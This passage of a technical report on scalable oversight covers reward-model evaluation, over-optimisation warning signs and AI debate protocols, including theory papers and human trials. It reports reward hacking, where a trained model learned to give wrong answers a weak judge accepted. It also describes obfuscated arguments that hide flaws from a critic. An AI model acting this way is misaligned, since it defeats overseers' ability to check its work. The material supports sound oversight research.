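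The panel's test set should therefore consist of recent outputs from the model being trained. To test how well the reward model selects answers, the team can also have it pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers to each prompt, then ask the panel to compare each pick with a random answer. If the reward keeps rising with the number of answers but the share of picks the panel prefers does not, the team has found the point at which to stop optimising for the reward.

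### Warning signs

| Sign | What it suggests | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Score gaps shrink from one batch to the next while accuracy holds steady | More random flips, or outputs that have become more alike | Have the panel judge a sample from both batches |
| The reward model agrees with the raters more often than with the panel | It has learned a mistake the raters share | Find what the disputed items have in common |
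| Its accuracy on raters' labels is higher than the raters' own match rate with the panel | Errors that aren't random, or a wrong estimate of the flip rate | Measure the flip rate separately for different kinds of item |
| Longer or more heavily formatted answers score higher when the panel sees no difference | A patterned error, or too little information in the labels | Add pairs in which the padded answer is worse |
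| Reward models trained on the same labels from different random starts rank many pairs differently | Too few labels, or very noisy ones | Buy more or better labels before optimising |
| Reward rises but the panel's win rate is flat or falling | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier version and collect comparisons of new outputs |

The score gaps in the first row can reveal noise that accuracy doesn't show. Wu could reliably detect when 10% of the labels were swapped by comparing groups of five reward models. Comparing two single models detected 10% swapping 64% of the time and 20% swapping every time. Both tests relied on models trained on the unswapped labels, which a real team doesn't have. A team can approximate these tests by training one reward model on panel labels and another on the same number of raters' labels for the same items, then comparing their score gaps.

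## Asking people about one step instead of the whole answer

A panel can only check outputs that its members have time to read. Reading a 60-page contract with 500 words per page takes about two hours at 238 words a minute, which costs $105 at $50 an hour. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to evaluate legal work, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgement, which is enough time to read about ten pages at that speed. Some documents ran to more than 100 pages, and the instructions allowed evaluators to skim.

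Skimming a contract is risky because mistakes as small as a misplaced comma have cost companies and governments millions of dollars (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the paper that gives this example, asks how a developer could get reliable feedback on a whole contract while showing a person only a few sentences of it. Its answer builds on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue about whether an answer is correct, and a person decides which of them is right.

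### How a debate finds the step to judge

Suppose a tenant with a 60-page lease asks whether the landlord may raise the rent on 1 July. One model, the writer, answers yes and sets out every step of its reasoning:

1. Clause 11 allows a rise if the landlord gives two months' written notice.
2. No other clause restricts clause 11.
3. The landlord gave written notice on 20 May.
4. 20 May is at least two months before 1 July.
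5. The landlord may therefore raise the rent on 1 July.

A rival model, the critic, points to step 4. A rater sees that the two dates are only six weeks apart and rejects the answer. If this takes two minutes, it costs $1.67 instead of $105. During training, the writer gets a reward when the rater accepts the disputed step, and the critic gets one when the rater rejects it.

A rater would have to read the whole lease to confirm step 2, but needs to read only one conflicting clause to reject it, such as a clause 38 that freezes the rent for a year. The check therefore depends heavily on the critic, because nobody will look at clause 38 if the critic doesn't find it.

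Software can also question a fresh copy of the writer that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, and check whether the two accounts match. This is called cross-examination, and it makes a false account harder to maintain.

With debate, a team would still have to train a reward model to predict people's verdicts, though on single steps rather than whole answers. At two minutes each, judging one step from each of the 1,024 outputs in the training run described at the start of this report would take 34 hours, and a run repeats that process many times.

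### What the theory counts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions without showing its reasons. No formula gives the answer, so the only way to be sure of it is to ask. They measure human effort by the number of questions the oracle is asked.

The paper shows that the number of questions people must answer does not grow with the length of the argument, and in the simplest version it is one. If the writer's conclusion is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the steps before it, and the critic can find that step by working through the argument. If every step is right, the writer passes whichever one the critic picks.

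This assumes that people could verify the full argument if they had enough time. It also assumes that both models can predict how people would judge each step, because they get no human judgements while preparing their arguments. The critic has to find the error, and the person has to judge the disputed step correctly.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count more finely. They ask how many bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, a judge has to read from the debate and the original input. For a calculation made of simple logical operations, the number is at most

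log₂(size) + 3

where size is the number of operations. For about a million operations, log₂(size) is 20, so the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of these give the location of the alleged error. The other three are the writer's result for that operation and the two inputs to it.

The judge can't get by with many fewer than 20 bits if the correct answer depends on every one of a million inputs. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has only about a million possible places to look. With fewer bits, there would be some inputs the judge could never read.

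This bound does not measure how long the human work takes. Software can read the 20-bit location as it would a page and line number. Checking a logical operation takes no judgement, but deciding whether a notice period is "reasonable" might take a lawyer an hour. The 2026 paper leaves open how the count changes when steps require human values.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the problem that when people break a vague task into parts, experts may still disagree about some of the parts. The method is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how often that is true is an open question.

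### When raters get the step wrong

If one rater isn't reliable enough, the team can have several vote on the disputed step and take the majority answer. If raters judge independently and are each right 80% of the time, it takes seven votes for the majority to be right at least 95% of the time. If they are each right 65% of the time, it takes 29. At the running example's prices, the seven careful raters would cost $35 and the 29 quick ones $29.

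As with the rental contract, extra votes don't help on steps that mislead most raters. Debate can make such steps more common, because training rewards the critic whenever raters reject a step, so the critic can learn to pick correct steps that people tend to misjudge. A team should therefore measure its raters' accuracy on steps that critics have chosen, since their accuracy on random steps could be much higher.

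Using models as voters doesn't solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels made up of copies of the same model and found correlations between their errors of 0.66 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.7, the average of any number of votes is at most as informative as about 1.4 independent votes. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

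Some steps have no single right answer, so the model predicts what share of people would accept them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the critic disputes this prediction, raters judge the study, and the model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

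The number of raters needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's opinions. If K is 1, shifting the chance of every human answer by one percentage point changes the chance of the final answer by at most about one point. Even then, the constants in the paper's proof require about 20 million answers on the disputed step. The researchers were interested in how the number grows, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. Still, their protocol has to detect differences of 0.17 percentage points, whereas checking a predicted share of 75% to within 5 points would take only about 290 answers.

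K can be as large as the number of steps, but the method saves human judgements only when K is well below the square root of that number. The proof also doesn't cover people who are consistently wrong about certain questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes by asking each team to supply two error rates, which a pilot could estimate: how often a check would pass a false claim even when done properly, and how often a person does the check incorrectly.

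### Arguments that tolerate some errors

In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They study what a checker can do with a single model and no critic.

Without a critic to point out the error, checking a result that depends on every answer being right takes a lot of work. If a conclusion rests on 1,000 human judgements and one wrong answer would reverse it, a checker would have to examine 950 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could change only when at least 5% of the answers were wrong, 59 random checks would be enough for the same chance of finding an error, even with a million judgements.

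Chen and colleagues call a calculation robust if its result stays the same when a small share ε of the answers are wrong. They prove that a checker then needs roughly 1/ε human answers, up to a constant factor, assuming standard limits on the model's computing power. Their full method also has to establish that the model asked the oracle the right questions. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people, though using a majority works only if those people make different mistakes.

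*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) reintroduces the critic with a protocol that adapts to how fragile each argument is. The protocol addresses a known weakness of debate, the obfuscated argument, in which a model produces a flawed argument so complicated that its rival can't find the flaw.

Their example is a claim that is true if most of the sound papers in a field support it. Suppose the writer says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is actually false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as support. That is a quarter of the papers counted as support, so a critic who picks one of those at random has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one. Eleven random picks would give a 96% chance of finding at least one.

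Now suppose the writer says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single mistake could reverse this majority, so the critic would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the critic object that the argument is too fragile, and the writer then loses, even if the claim is true.

The researchers measure fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If each supporting claim rests on further claims, through d levels, one random path through the argument exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Three levels with 99 claims at each branching give 970,299 final claims. If ρ = 4, about 191 random paths, each ending in one human judgement, give a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion. The researchers also prove that any method that treats people as an oracle needs a number of judgements that grows with ρ^d. In this example, such a method would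 need at least 58 judgements to be right 95% of the time.

If the critic has already located the error, it needs only one human judgement, as in the 2023 result. But locating the error could require the critic to examine all 970,299 claims. The October protocol avoids that work but requires more human judgements.

Those judgements would also have to be very reliable. If seven careful raters voted on each of the 191 claims, about six of the verdicts would be wrong by chance, and a correct argument would almost certainly fail at least one check. Keeping the total risk of a false alarm below 5% would take 27 independent votes on each claim. Taking seven votes on every claim and collecting more only on those that fail would require fewer votes overall.

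These methods don't suit every task. If one bad clause can ruin a contract, spot checks can't show that the contract is safe. They can only support a weaker conclusion, such as that at least 95% of the clauses are sound. To show that the whole contract is safe, the team still depends on a critic that can find any bad clause.

### Trials with human judges

The most recent trial with people provides some support for debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed decisions by 507 people recruited online. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Most then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which wrote three contributions of up to 100 words. A comparison group questioned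 a single model that argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, three votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant. The people who questioned a single model became more confident without becoming more accurate.

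Even so, 57.6% is a low score. Only 92 people judged alone in that group, so the result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points and could be no better than chance. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low accuracy before the debate. If raters were right 57.6% of the time, it would take about 115 independent votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

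Majority voting probably added little. The researchers assembled the groups of three afterwards from people who had judged the same debate in three different conditions. After reading, individuals in those conditions were right 54% to 63% of the time, and majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, near the top of that range. In one of the conditions, people then discussed the debate in small groups, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

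Confidence was more informative. In the groups where people judged alone or with other people, those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A team could use these ratings to decide which verdicts need more votes.

Earlier trials had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to answer difficult questions after talking to a GPT-4 model that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers first helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online. Confirmation bias may also lead raters to accept a bad step when they know that the writer is usually right.

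*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which short debates about reading passages did not significantly improve people's accuracy. A later study found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Adding a critic raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic also kept the judge reliable for much longer. Without it, the model soon learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because the critic won almost every debate in early tests by writing at length. This is good evidence that debate can improve training, but no people took part.

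None of these trials measured the promised saving in human effort. Carro and colleagues' judges read entire debates, and the questions were short, so the judges had no long document to avoid reading. The 2026 paper on bits lists as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

A team could test this with a set of contracts, some containing planted errors. One group of raters would have 20 minutes for each whole contract, while another would spend two minutes on the step a critic disputes. The second group would take a tenth of the time per verdict, but lower accuracy could cancel most of that saving. If the first group were right 80% of the time and the second only 60%, each verdict from the second group would provide a ninth as much information, by the earlier (1 − 2e)² rule.
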